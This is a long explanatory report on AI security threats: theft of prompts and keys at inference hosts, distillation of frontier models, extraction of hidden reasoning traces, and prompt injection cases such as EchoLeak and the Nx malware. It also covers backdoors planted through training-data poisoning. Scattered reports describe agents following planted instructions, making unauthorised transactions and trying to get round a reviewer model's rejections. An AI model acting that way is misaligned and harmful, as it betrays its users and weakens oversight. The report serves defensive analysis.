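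The thief tried some of the keys within hours. Once inside the bait account, the thief looked for stored secrets and tried to create new keys for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. If the keys had belonged to a real customer, the thief could have used the stolen prompt to gain access to models at a different company.

Some of the stolen prompts were sent with a setting called zero data retention, under which the host promises not to store a prompt after answering it. The promise covers only the host, so an intruder can still copy prompts as they come in. Sellers on one marketplace got prompts without breaking in, by offering models at the lowest price and reading the requests that customers sent them. One service forwarded some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling its customers.

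OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three hosts and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one host's service for one model). It said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. By December 1 it had not named the three hosts, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), and they may not be the three where Dragos found intruders.

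The Chinese developer MiniMax responded to OpenRouter's findings two days later. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), MiniMax admitted that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests and visited some of them, even when the request was labeled zero-retention. The company said it had found no other disclosure to third parties.

Everything Dragos caught people taking came from prompts. The bait could not have detected a theft of weights, so the experiment is no evidence that the hosts' weights were safe.

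### Limiting what a vendor's keys can do

Anthropic, Uber and customers of OpenRouter all depended on the security of companies they did not run. Every contractor, host or software vendor that can use a model, or that stores keys to one, gives thieves another possible way to get access. SecurityWeek reports a breach at Braintrust, a vendor that stored its customers' keys to AI services. Those keys could be stolen from Braintrust even if the customers' own systems were secure. The breach affected at least one customer, and three more saw suspicious jumps in their AI use.

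A company therefore needs an inventory of its vendors that records what data and keys each one has, and what those keys give access to, so that it can cut a vendor off quickly. Uber cut its data connections on October 9, the day it heard about the breach, and Notion disconnected from Fireworks within a day. In both cases the attacker already had the data, so it also helps to give vendors less data. For a developer, the inventory should show which people at which suppliers can reach each unreleased model.

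Unit 42 recommends replacing permanent keys with ones that expire quickly. This would probably have helped Cursor, whose session records dated mostly from 2025. Any credentials from that year were at least nine months old by October 2026, so short-lived ones would have expired. Expiry protects less against a thief who acts within minutes, or who uses a stolen key to create new ones, as the thief in the Dragos experiment tried to do.

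Companies can also make a key work only from certain internet addresses, so a thief cannot use it from elsewhere. Cursor extended this kind of restriction to more of its vendors after the attack. Such restrictions do not stop an intruder working inside the vendor's own network, as the one at Fireworks was on October 24.

Alerts on unusual use are best at catching resellers, because a transfer station can sharply increase the victim's usage overnight. A spending cap limits the damage even if nobody sees the alert in time. But Unit 42 warns that a thief with a powerful enough account can remove the cap and turn off the alerts, so someone else should control those settings. A handful of forum members trying out Mythos would hardly have changed total usage. To catch them, Anthropic or its supplier would have had to notice that unauthorized people were using the model.

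Fake credentials can reveal thefts that usage figures miss. A company can plant them in its own prompts and treat any use of them as a sign of a breach. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to check its hosts continually.

Most of these measures cost little, but the companies best placed to introduce them do not always bear the losses. Many AI providers set no default limit on an account's usage because customers dislike interruptions. When a thief runs up a large bill, the provider usually charges the customer, so it has less reason to change the default.

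## Can a rival copy a model by questioning it?

Someone who cannot steal a model's weights can still copy much of what it does by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. But in the same disclosure Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. By September the American and Chinese governments were publicly arguing about it.

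### Learning from probabilities and from answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token it knows and then picks one. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and everything else 3%. In the classical form of distillation, the student calculates its own probabilities for the same text, and an algorithm adjusts the student's weights to bring the two sets closer together. It does this by reducing a number called the loss:

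loss = sum over all possible tokens of *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*)

Here *p* is the teacher's probability for a token and *q* is the student's. A student that gave Canberra 60%, Sydney 30% and everything else 10% would have a loss of about 0.23. The loss is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly.

This is an efficient way to learn because each example gives the student the teacher's probabilities for every answer, right or wrong. But it requires all of those probabilities, which a developer has and a customer normally doesn't. It is also simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens.

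Through an API, a rival usually gets only the written answer. It then trains the student to make that answer more probable:

loss = − (sum over the tokens in the answer of log *q*)

If the teacher writes "Canberra", the student learns nothing about Sydney. But if the rival asks 100 times, Sydney should turn up about seven times. With enough answers, the student learns roughly what it would have learned from the teacher's probabilities, though the rival has to ask many more questions.

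A teacher can also help without giving answers to imitate. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. These grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Distillers may also collect tens of thousands of tasks for the student to practise on.

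### What the student learns, and what it misses

Distillation works well for skills that a teacher model can demonstrate in writing, such as solving a problem step by step or fixing code. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, gives several examples. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. A third team had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several programming agents and trained a smaller model on the plans.

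Qwen2.5-72B was already a capable model before it saw any of o1's answers. Distillation adds skills to a model already trained on huge amounts of text, so it doesn't remove the need for that training or the chips it requires. The student model also learns little about subjects the questions left out. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memo quoted by Asia Times that copied models don't match the original's full performance, though they "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". The Shanghai researchers worried that developers who rely too much on distillation will depend on other people's breakthroughs.

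The student may also lack the teacher's safeguards. Filters and account checks run on the developer's servers and aren't copied, and a rival collecting useful answers has good reason to discard refusals. Anthropic therefore thinks illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep these protections. This is plausible, but the company's disclosure contains no safety tests of the three rivals' models, and a rival can add its own safeguards.

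### About 670 exchanges an account

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding, reasoning and using tools.

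Sixteen million exchanges is far more than any normal customer needs, but spread over 24,000 accounts it averages only about 670 each. A programmer who uses Claude all day could reach that in a few weeks. A limit of 500 exchanges per account would have annoyed such programmers, and the rivals could have collected the same material by using 8,000 more accounts.

Anthropic later accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign, according to a Reuters report in The Standard about a letter from Anthropic. The letter alleged more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. These figures give a better idea of the daily rate, since they average about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or about 26 a day.

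Some of the accounts were probably more conspicuous. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of them, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, and a per-account limit might have caught some of them.

To catch the quieter accounts, a developer has to look for what they have in common. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such request would not raise suspicion, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, would. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. Anthropic used data attached to the requests to trace some to particular researchers at DeepSeek and match others to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot.

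Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers, such as the transfer stations that also trade in stolen keys. One reseller's network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The mixing also makes it harder to accuse the right people. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, cautions that using a transfer station does not prove that a customer is distilling.

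SCSP describes Anthropic's figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic's account is probably at least partly true, since OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks in February. Google's case involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. But the exact counts in Anthropic's account, and the names of the companies responsible, depend on logs that Anthropic has not published.

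### Getting at the hidden reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often hide this reasoning trace and give customers at most a summary. Traces are especially useful for distillation because they show the student model how to reach an answer. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security tasks in which student models trained on exact traces outperformed those trained on summaries.

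According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer and write it out step by step. This may not be the reasoning Claude actually used, but another model can still learn from it.

Other distillers tried to get the real reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity in one such campaign to early July 2026. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to make them reproduce the protected reasoning, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

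In October, the security company Xint disclosed a flaw in OpenAI's API that exposed raw reasoning traces (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*). The flaw was in compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. According to *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026), Xint's researchers could move traces from one model to another, which could make it cheaper to distil a rival's system.

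OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, sets out the company's defences against single requests and coordinated campaigns. O'Shei explains that a filter checks whether the model is leaking its reasoning in the instructions it sends to outside tools, and that the API drops stored reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

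This is a big improvement, at least against the attacks that OpenAI tried. But a distiller can tolerate many failures. At 0.2%, 16 million attempts would produce 32,000 traces, more than six times the number of answers the Shanghai researchers took from o1. OpenAI therefore also needs to detect the failed attempts.

### Washington's accusations and Beijing's reply

Kratsios sent the memo to the heads of federal agencies on April 23, 2026. In it, he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The administration promised to share intelligence with American AI companies, help them coordinate, work with them on good defensive practices and "explore" ways to hold the culprits accountable. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* quotes Kratsios's warning that companies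 relying on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models.

The government gave far more detail on September 8, when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory naming six companies. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the evidence against each.

| Company | American models it allegedly distilled | When | What it allegedly improved |
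|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Since mid-2025 | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Late 2025 | Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Claude, Gemini | Late 2025 | M2 |
| StepFun | Claude, several GPT-5 versions | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | By mid-2026 | Step-by-step reasoning |

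According to the agencies, the companies sent requests directly through the developers' APIs, through cloud providers and through services that automatically hide who the user is. They also used transfer stations and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. If a developer blocked one route, software switched to another.

The agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use their maximum allowance, and share what they find with other developers, cloud providers and resellers. They also recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training.

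Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August, nor Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 until that September. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3, but in that case their dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot also includes OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could use without a fake account.

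The agencies' claim about the Chinese government is also weaker than the headlines suggest. They say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this does not mean the government directed them. Reuters found that official Chinese documents encourage distillation but do not tell companies to distil American models.

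China's commerce ministry replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the ministry's view that the accusations are groundless and that distillation is "essentially a neutral technical means" also common among American companies. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies. A fuller translation, the ministry's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), also accuses American companies of imposing unfair terms on users, such as broad geographic restrictions.

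The ministry is right that distillation is a neutral technique and that American companies use it. But the Chinese models it says they distil are ones that Chinese developers have opened to companies worldwide, whereas Anthropic forbids rivals to train on Claude's answers without permission. The ministry had gone further in July, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models at all, while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. That denial is hard to believe because Alibaba's own researchers have published a paper about training on GPT-4's output, but the paper does not show that Alibaba used fake accounts or worked on an industrial scale.

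### Is it theft?

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competing ones. A company that agrees to those terms and then ignores them has broken a contract, which is usually a matter for a civil court. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. American copyright law does not help much, because it protects the work of human authors and most of Claude's answers have no human author. According to Osmonbekov (2026), current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Congress is considering a bill that would authorise sanctions for it.

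The case for calling distillation theft is stronger when the distiller has also done something else wrong. Using a stolen account is a crime regardless of the questions put to the model, and opening thousands of accounts under false names may be fraud. Hidden reasoning traces are also more like trade secrets than ordinary answers are, because the developer tries to keep them from customers. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, American officials claimed only that some of this activity could amount to intellectual-property theft. Chinese officials replied that they were open to acting in such cases but promised nothing specific.

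CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission. The lawsuits don't excuse fake accounts, but they make it harder for those companies to argue that training on somebody else's output is theft in itself.

### How much of China's progress comes from copying?

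The American agencies infer from the size and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of the six companies' strategy. One American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

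The number of exchanges alone does not show how much a rival gained. Anthropic attributed less than 1% of its February total to DeepSeek, the company whose progress has alarmed Americans most, but a few thousand well-chosen answers can noticeably improve a model. Even a small campaign may therefore be valuable, and a huge one may include many exchanges that add little.

The timing does not suggest that distillation was the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed. SCSP reproduces an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks. On this index, the best American model led the best Chinese one by roughly 26 points in September 2023, about three in January 2025 and about nine in November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before or near the start of the campaigns that the agencies describe, and the gap widened during a year in which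 several of those campaigns were running. This evidence is limited, because Chinese companies may have distilled American models earlier without anyone reporting it, and SCSP read the points off a chart by eye.

The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and K3 came within five points of that model on the same index. Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on June 9, 2026, and Moonshot released K3 about five weeks later, on July 16. That is enough time to improve a nearly finished model, but not to build one from the start. The copied answers may have improved K3 considerably, but Moonshot must already have had a very strong model.

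The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The criticism is fair, but SecureWorld notes that the agencies give no independent estimate of the true cost. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions against the Chinese companies, concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any of them. Anthropic also has an interest in this argument, because it has long supported restrictions on selling chips to China and says that rapid Chinese progress makes them look ineffective when they are not.

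### What the defences cost honest customers

The most controversial defence is to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. According to SecureWorld, these answers could use shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, or a different style. The agencies want developers to keep this secret because a distiller who knows will move to another account. But they say developers should tell legitimate safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes.

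The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer who is wrongly flagged gets worse answers and has no way of knowing. Wrong flags could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of honest accounts. It would flag 22,500 distillers and nearly 100,000 honest customers. Even if it flagged only 0.1% of honest accounts, it would still flag about 10,000 honest customers.

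Honest customers who do a lot of repetitive work, such as running benchmarks, are the most likely to look like distillers. Giving them a different but correct line of reasoning would do little harm, but shallower reasoning could cause real damage if, say, an engineer relied on it to check a design. Asking a suspicious account for proof of identity first would be fairer, although it would give a distiller some warning. Anthropic already checks more carefully before it opens accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the programmes that fraudsters exploited most.

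Hiding the reasoning traces affects every customer, including those nobody suspects of copying the model. O'Shei argues that people pay for those tokens and need to see them, because a trace often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Someone who can read it may be able to stop the agent before it deletes the wrong files. A summary helps, but it can leave out the detail that would have revealed the mistake.

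Better information sharing between companies would burden customers less. A campaign that looks like ordinary use at Anthropic may be obvious once the company compares payment details and internet addresses with OpenAI and a cloud provider. But according to Just Security, the companies share little about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to tell each other. The agencies ask them to share more but, as SecureWorld points out, do not specify who would organise the sharing or what legal protection the companies would have.

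## How can a model be turned against its own user or owner?

A hijacker can take over an agent that already works for someone by getting instructions to it, without stealing or copying the model. The usual method is prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something the agent will read. A hijacker can also tamper with a model before anyone uses it, either by poisoning its training data or by working at the company that builds it. Prompt injection is a common problem for companies that run agents, while most of the evidence about tampering comes from experiments on small models.

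### Orders and data in one stream

When someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the software around the model combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the page. It puts markers between the parts, but the model still receives them as a single stream of tokens. Training makes the model likely to obey the developer and user and to treat the page only as text to summarise, but nothing forces it to do so. Ordinary software can avoid this problem. For example, a programmer can send commands and data to a database separately, so the database won't run a customer's name as a command even if it looks like one.

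*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to rate a paper from 1 to 10. If the paper's author has hidden an instruction in it to award a 10, perhaps in an invisible font, the model may do so. Rescorla cites a researcher who in 2025 found hidden instructions, such as to write only positive reviews, in 18 papers on a preprint site. It is unclear whether the instructions worked.

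### A leak without a click

Hijacking an agent with access to a company's files can do much more damage than eliciting a flattering review. Security researchers showed this in 2025 with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches a company's emails and documents to answer employees' questions. An attacker could use the flaw to extract data without the victim doing anything (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

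The attack began with an email to an employee that contained instructions for Copilot. The employee didn't have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot a normal question about work, Copilot would retrieve the attacker's email along with genuine documents. It would then follow the planted instructions and select confidential information from what it had retrieved. Its answer would contain a link to outside content, which the application loaded automatically, and the request for that content would carry the information to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and there is no public evidence that anyone used it against a real customer.

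The attack worked only because Copilot could access private data, read text from a stranger and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities would have prevented the leak, but an assistant that handles someone's email needs all three.

Agents can also pick up instructions from places their owners never directed them to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an agent with a browsing task could also reach a simulated message board, where messages encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the messages' instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% figure is not an estimate of how often it happens in normal use.

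### Malware that gives orders to AI tools

In August 2025, an attacker exploited AI tools that the victims had installed themselves. The attacker started with Nx, a free program that many developers use to build and test software. According to Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, a flaw in the project's automated workflow let the attacker obtain a token for publishing new versions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware* reports that the first malicious version came out on the morning of August 26, and seven more followed by the next day.

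Installing one of these versions also ran a hidden script. It collected login tokens and other secrets from the developer's computer, then checked for the Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q command-line tools. If it found one, it started the tool with permission prompts turned off and instructed it to list files that might be valuable, such as cryptocurrency wallets. The script then published what it had found in a new public repository on the victim's own GitHub account, where the attacker could collect it without running a server.

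This hijacking was not a prompt injection, because the script sent its instructions through the same channel the owner would have used. Even a model that perfectly distinguished instructions from data would have followed them.

The AI part of the attack did not work very well. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* analyses stolen data from more than a thousand of the roughly 1,700 users whose secrets became public. About half of the victims had at least one of the three AI tools, though some had not set theirs up properly or had run out of credit. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini's default settings, which confine it to the current project's folder, blocked almost a quarter of its searches. In many other cases the tool looked only in Nx's own folder and found nothing sensitive.

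The AI step succeeded in less than a quarter of cases. It led to the theft of more than 20,000 files, but Wiz found fewer than 100 working secrets in them, compared with more than 2,000 from the attack's first phase as a whole. The attacker kept changing the instructions during the attack, and one version, which presented the search as an authorised security test, seems to have led to more refusals.

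The attacker did more damage with stolen GitHub tokens than with the AI tools, and used the tokens to make public over 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the first batch of leaked secrets. The AI tools performed poorly, but that is little reassurance for late 2026, because agents have become far better at long tasks. The folder limits would still help, because they don't depend on the model recognising an attack.

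### How the risk adds up

An attacker who fails can usually try again, for example by changing the wording or by sending the same email to another hundred people. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A company whose agent reads thousands of outside messages a day could therefore block 99% of attempts and still expect a determined attacker to get through.

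Repeated prompt injection attempts are not independent of one another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the strongest attacks from the security company Gray Swan succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The likely reason for the difference is that some situations are easy to exploit and others are almost impossible to exploit, so an attacker who has failed 50 times will probably fail the next 50 times too.

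Newer models resist attacks better. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Gray Swan's attacks broke through Astra's defences within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks covered coding, tool use and computer control. Anthropic wrote in June that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark.

An agent's vulnerability to attack can depend as much on its setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. But when it controlled a computer through the screen without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time.

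| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer control, no extra safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer control, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
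| GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed tasks | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, mixed tasks | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |

The two companies' figures come from different sets of attacks, so the table doesn't show whose model is safer. Resistance rates are much higher against OpenAI's own automated attacks. Astra resisted 99.79% of them per query, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cross reports 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol. If attempts were independent, the gap of less than three percentage points between Astra and GPT-6 Sol would mean that an attacker needs about 330 attempts for an even chance of success against Astra, compared with about 24 against GPT-6 Sol.

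All these percentages cover only the attacks that testers thought to include. Heaton's *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (2026) describes how Anthropic hired an outside firm to test a setting in Claude Code, its programming agent, in which an automatic check replaces most requests for the user's approval. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that setting, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. Both results can be correct, because repeating a scenario ten times measures how reliably the model handles that scenario, not how it handles attacks outside the 72. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks from PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini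 4.

### What the defences cost

Rescorla concludes that nobody knows how to defend robustly against prompt injection, and that doing so may not be feasible with current kinds of language model. Developers can make attacks rarer, and deployers can limit the damage when one succeeds. Most ways of doing this also make the agent less useful.

One approach is to separate trusted from untrusted input. Developers train models to give the user's instructions priority over anything in a web page or a file, which is how OpenAI improved Astra's results. This barely inconveniences users, but it only makes attacks less likely to succeed. A stricter design has the agent decide on its steps before it reads anything from outside. A second model, with no access to tools, then reads the untrusted text and returns only the information needed, such as a date. Planted instructions can corrupt the date but can't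 add a step, such as forwarding the inbox. However, the agent can't change its plan when it learns something, so its owner could no longer tell it to read a colleague's email and do whatever the colleague needs, which is the sort of job people want to hand over. Rescorla adds that defences of this type don't help when the answer itself is the target, as with the rigged reviews.

Under least privilege, an agent gets only the access that its current task requires. An agent that books meetings needs access to a calendar but not to the company's accounts. If every AI tool in the Nx attack had been confined to its project folder, the search for wallets elsewhere on the computer would have failed. Detailed permission systems for agents came third in importance in the expert ranking by Gekker and colleagues. The deployer or the user has to set the permissions, which means predicting what each task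 will need. If they allow too little, the agent stops partway through the task, and many people will respond by granting access to everything.

Asking a human to approve risky actions can prevent serious mistakes. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when to stop and ask, for example before a purchase. In simulated office work, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's rate fell less, from 6.8% to 4.3%, and its rate of leaking data hardly changed (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). OpenAI made these tests hard with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions, so the figures mainly measure an agent's mistakes, not its resistance to a hijacker. A hijacked model might ignore a policy that exists only in its instructions. Having the surrounding software block the action until a person clicks to approve it is safer.

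But people who have to click a button every few minutes soon stop reading what they approve. Heaton reports that the automatic check has been the default in Claude Code since mid-August 2026. OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, in which a second model reviews commands that would run outside the agent's permitted area. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the reviewer's rejections 5% of the time, usually by trying something very similar, while Astra never did. Automatic review interrupts people less than human review does, but the reviewer is also a language model, and an attacker may be able to fool it too.

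Isolation means running the agent on a separate machine or in a sealed part of one, with no valuable credentials and little or no internet access. Anyone who hijacks the agent then finds nothing to steal. This works for a programmer who wants an agent to fix one piece of code, but not for an agent that books travel or acts as a personal assistant, which needs outside access for almost everything it does. Isolation also stops protecting the user once the agent's output is used elsewhere, so the programmer still has to check the code.

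For most deployers, a sensible compromise is to let an agent read widely or act freely, but not both in the same session. A research agent can browse the whole web if it can't see private files. An agent that pays invoices should take instructions only from its owner and need approval to pay anyone new. These limits are less convenient, but they will still protect the user or owner if the next test of the model misses something.

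### Poison in the training data

These defences assume that the model is honest but easy to mislead, but an attacker who can influence its training may not need to mislead it. Developers first pretrain a language model on huge quantities of text, much of it from the public web, and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of chosen examples. Anyone can publish a web page that a developer might collect for pretraining. Rescorla cites Russia's "Pravda" network, which publishes large amounts of disinformation meant to influence models this way.

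Propaganda is meant to affect a model's answers to everyone. A backdoor is harder to notice because it stays inactive until the trigger appears. Earlier researchers generally assumed that an attacker would have to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger models generally received more text, as is normal practice. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a stretch of gibberish. A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behave normally.

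The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they trained an existing model to comply with harmful requests if a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

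A backdoor that makes a model write gibberish is about the simplest kind, and few attackers would gain much from it. The researchers did not test whether it would survive the safety training that turns a pretrained model into a product. In a related experiment, where the backdoor switched a model from English to German, further training on clean data gradually weakened it. Frontier models also have far more than 13 billion weights. The 250-document result is therefore a good reason to stop assuming that a bigger dataset dilutes the danger, but it doesn't establish how many documents a useful attack on a commercial model would need.

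Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, came closer to a useful attack. They poisoned the pretraining data of three small models, then used only clean data to train them as agents. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website, and the attacker could change that program at any time. One trigger was a company's name in a file's location, which the attacker would not have to plant because it would already be on the victim's computer.

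The backdoor remained after all the clean training. Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 tries at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the malicious command at least once. The attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the model with 4 billion weights, 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion and 13.1% for the smallest. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. They also did about as well as unpoisoned models on tests of ability, so a company that ran only the usual tests would not have noticed the backdoor.

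This took far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues poisoned about 500,000, or 0.1% of the data. When they used only 2,500, with a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, and that figure comes from a single training run. The larger models were more vulnerable, but even 4 billion weights is tiny by commercial standards, and nobody has published the same experiment on a frontier model. The command was also always the same. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant something more flexible, such as a habit of adding subtle security flaws to the code the agent writes.

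They doubt that filters can solve the problem, because the poisoned documents can look like ordinary technical writing and a filter would have to catch nearly all of them. They have more confidence in limiting what the agent can do, through isolation, least privilege and human approval, because these controls can stop a malicious command whether it came from an email or from the model's training.

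### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Souly and colleagues found that clean data made little difference to the effect of poisoned data. A later experiment showed that clean data can make things worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had a model answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. The requests came from a user called Michael, and the answers contained only numbers. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 of these lists. Earlier research had found that such lists can pass on a model's habits, but this copy never answered in German.

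The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users with no instruction about German. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

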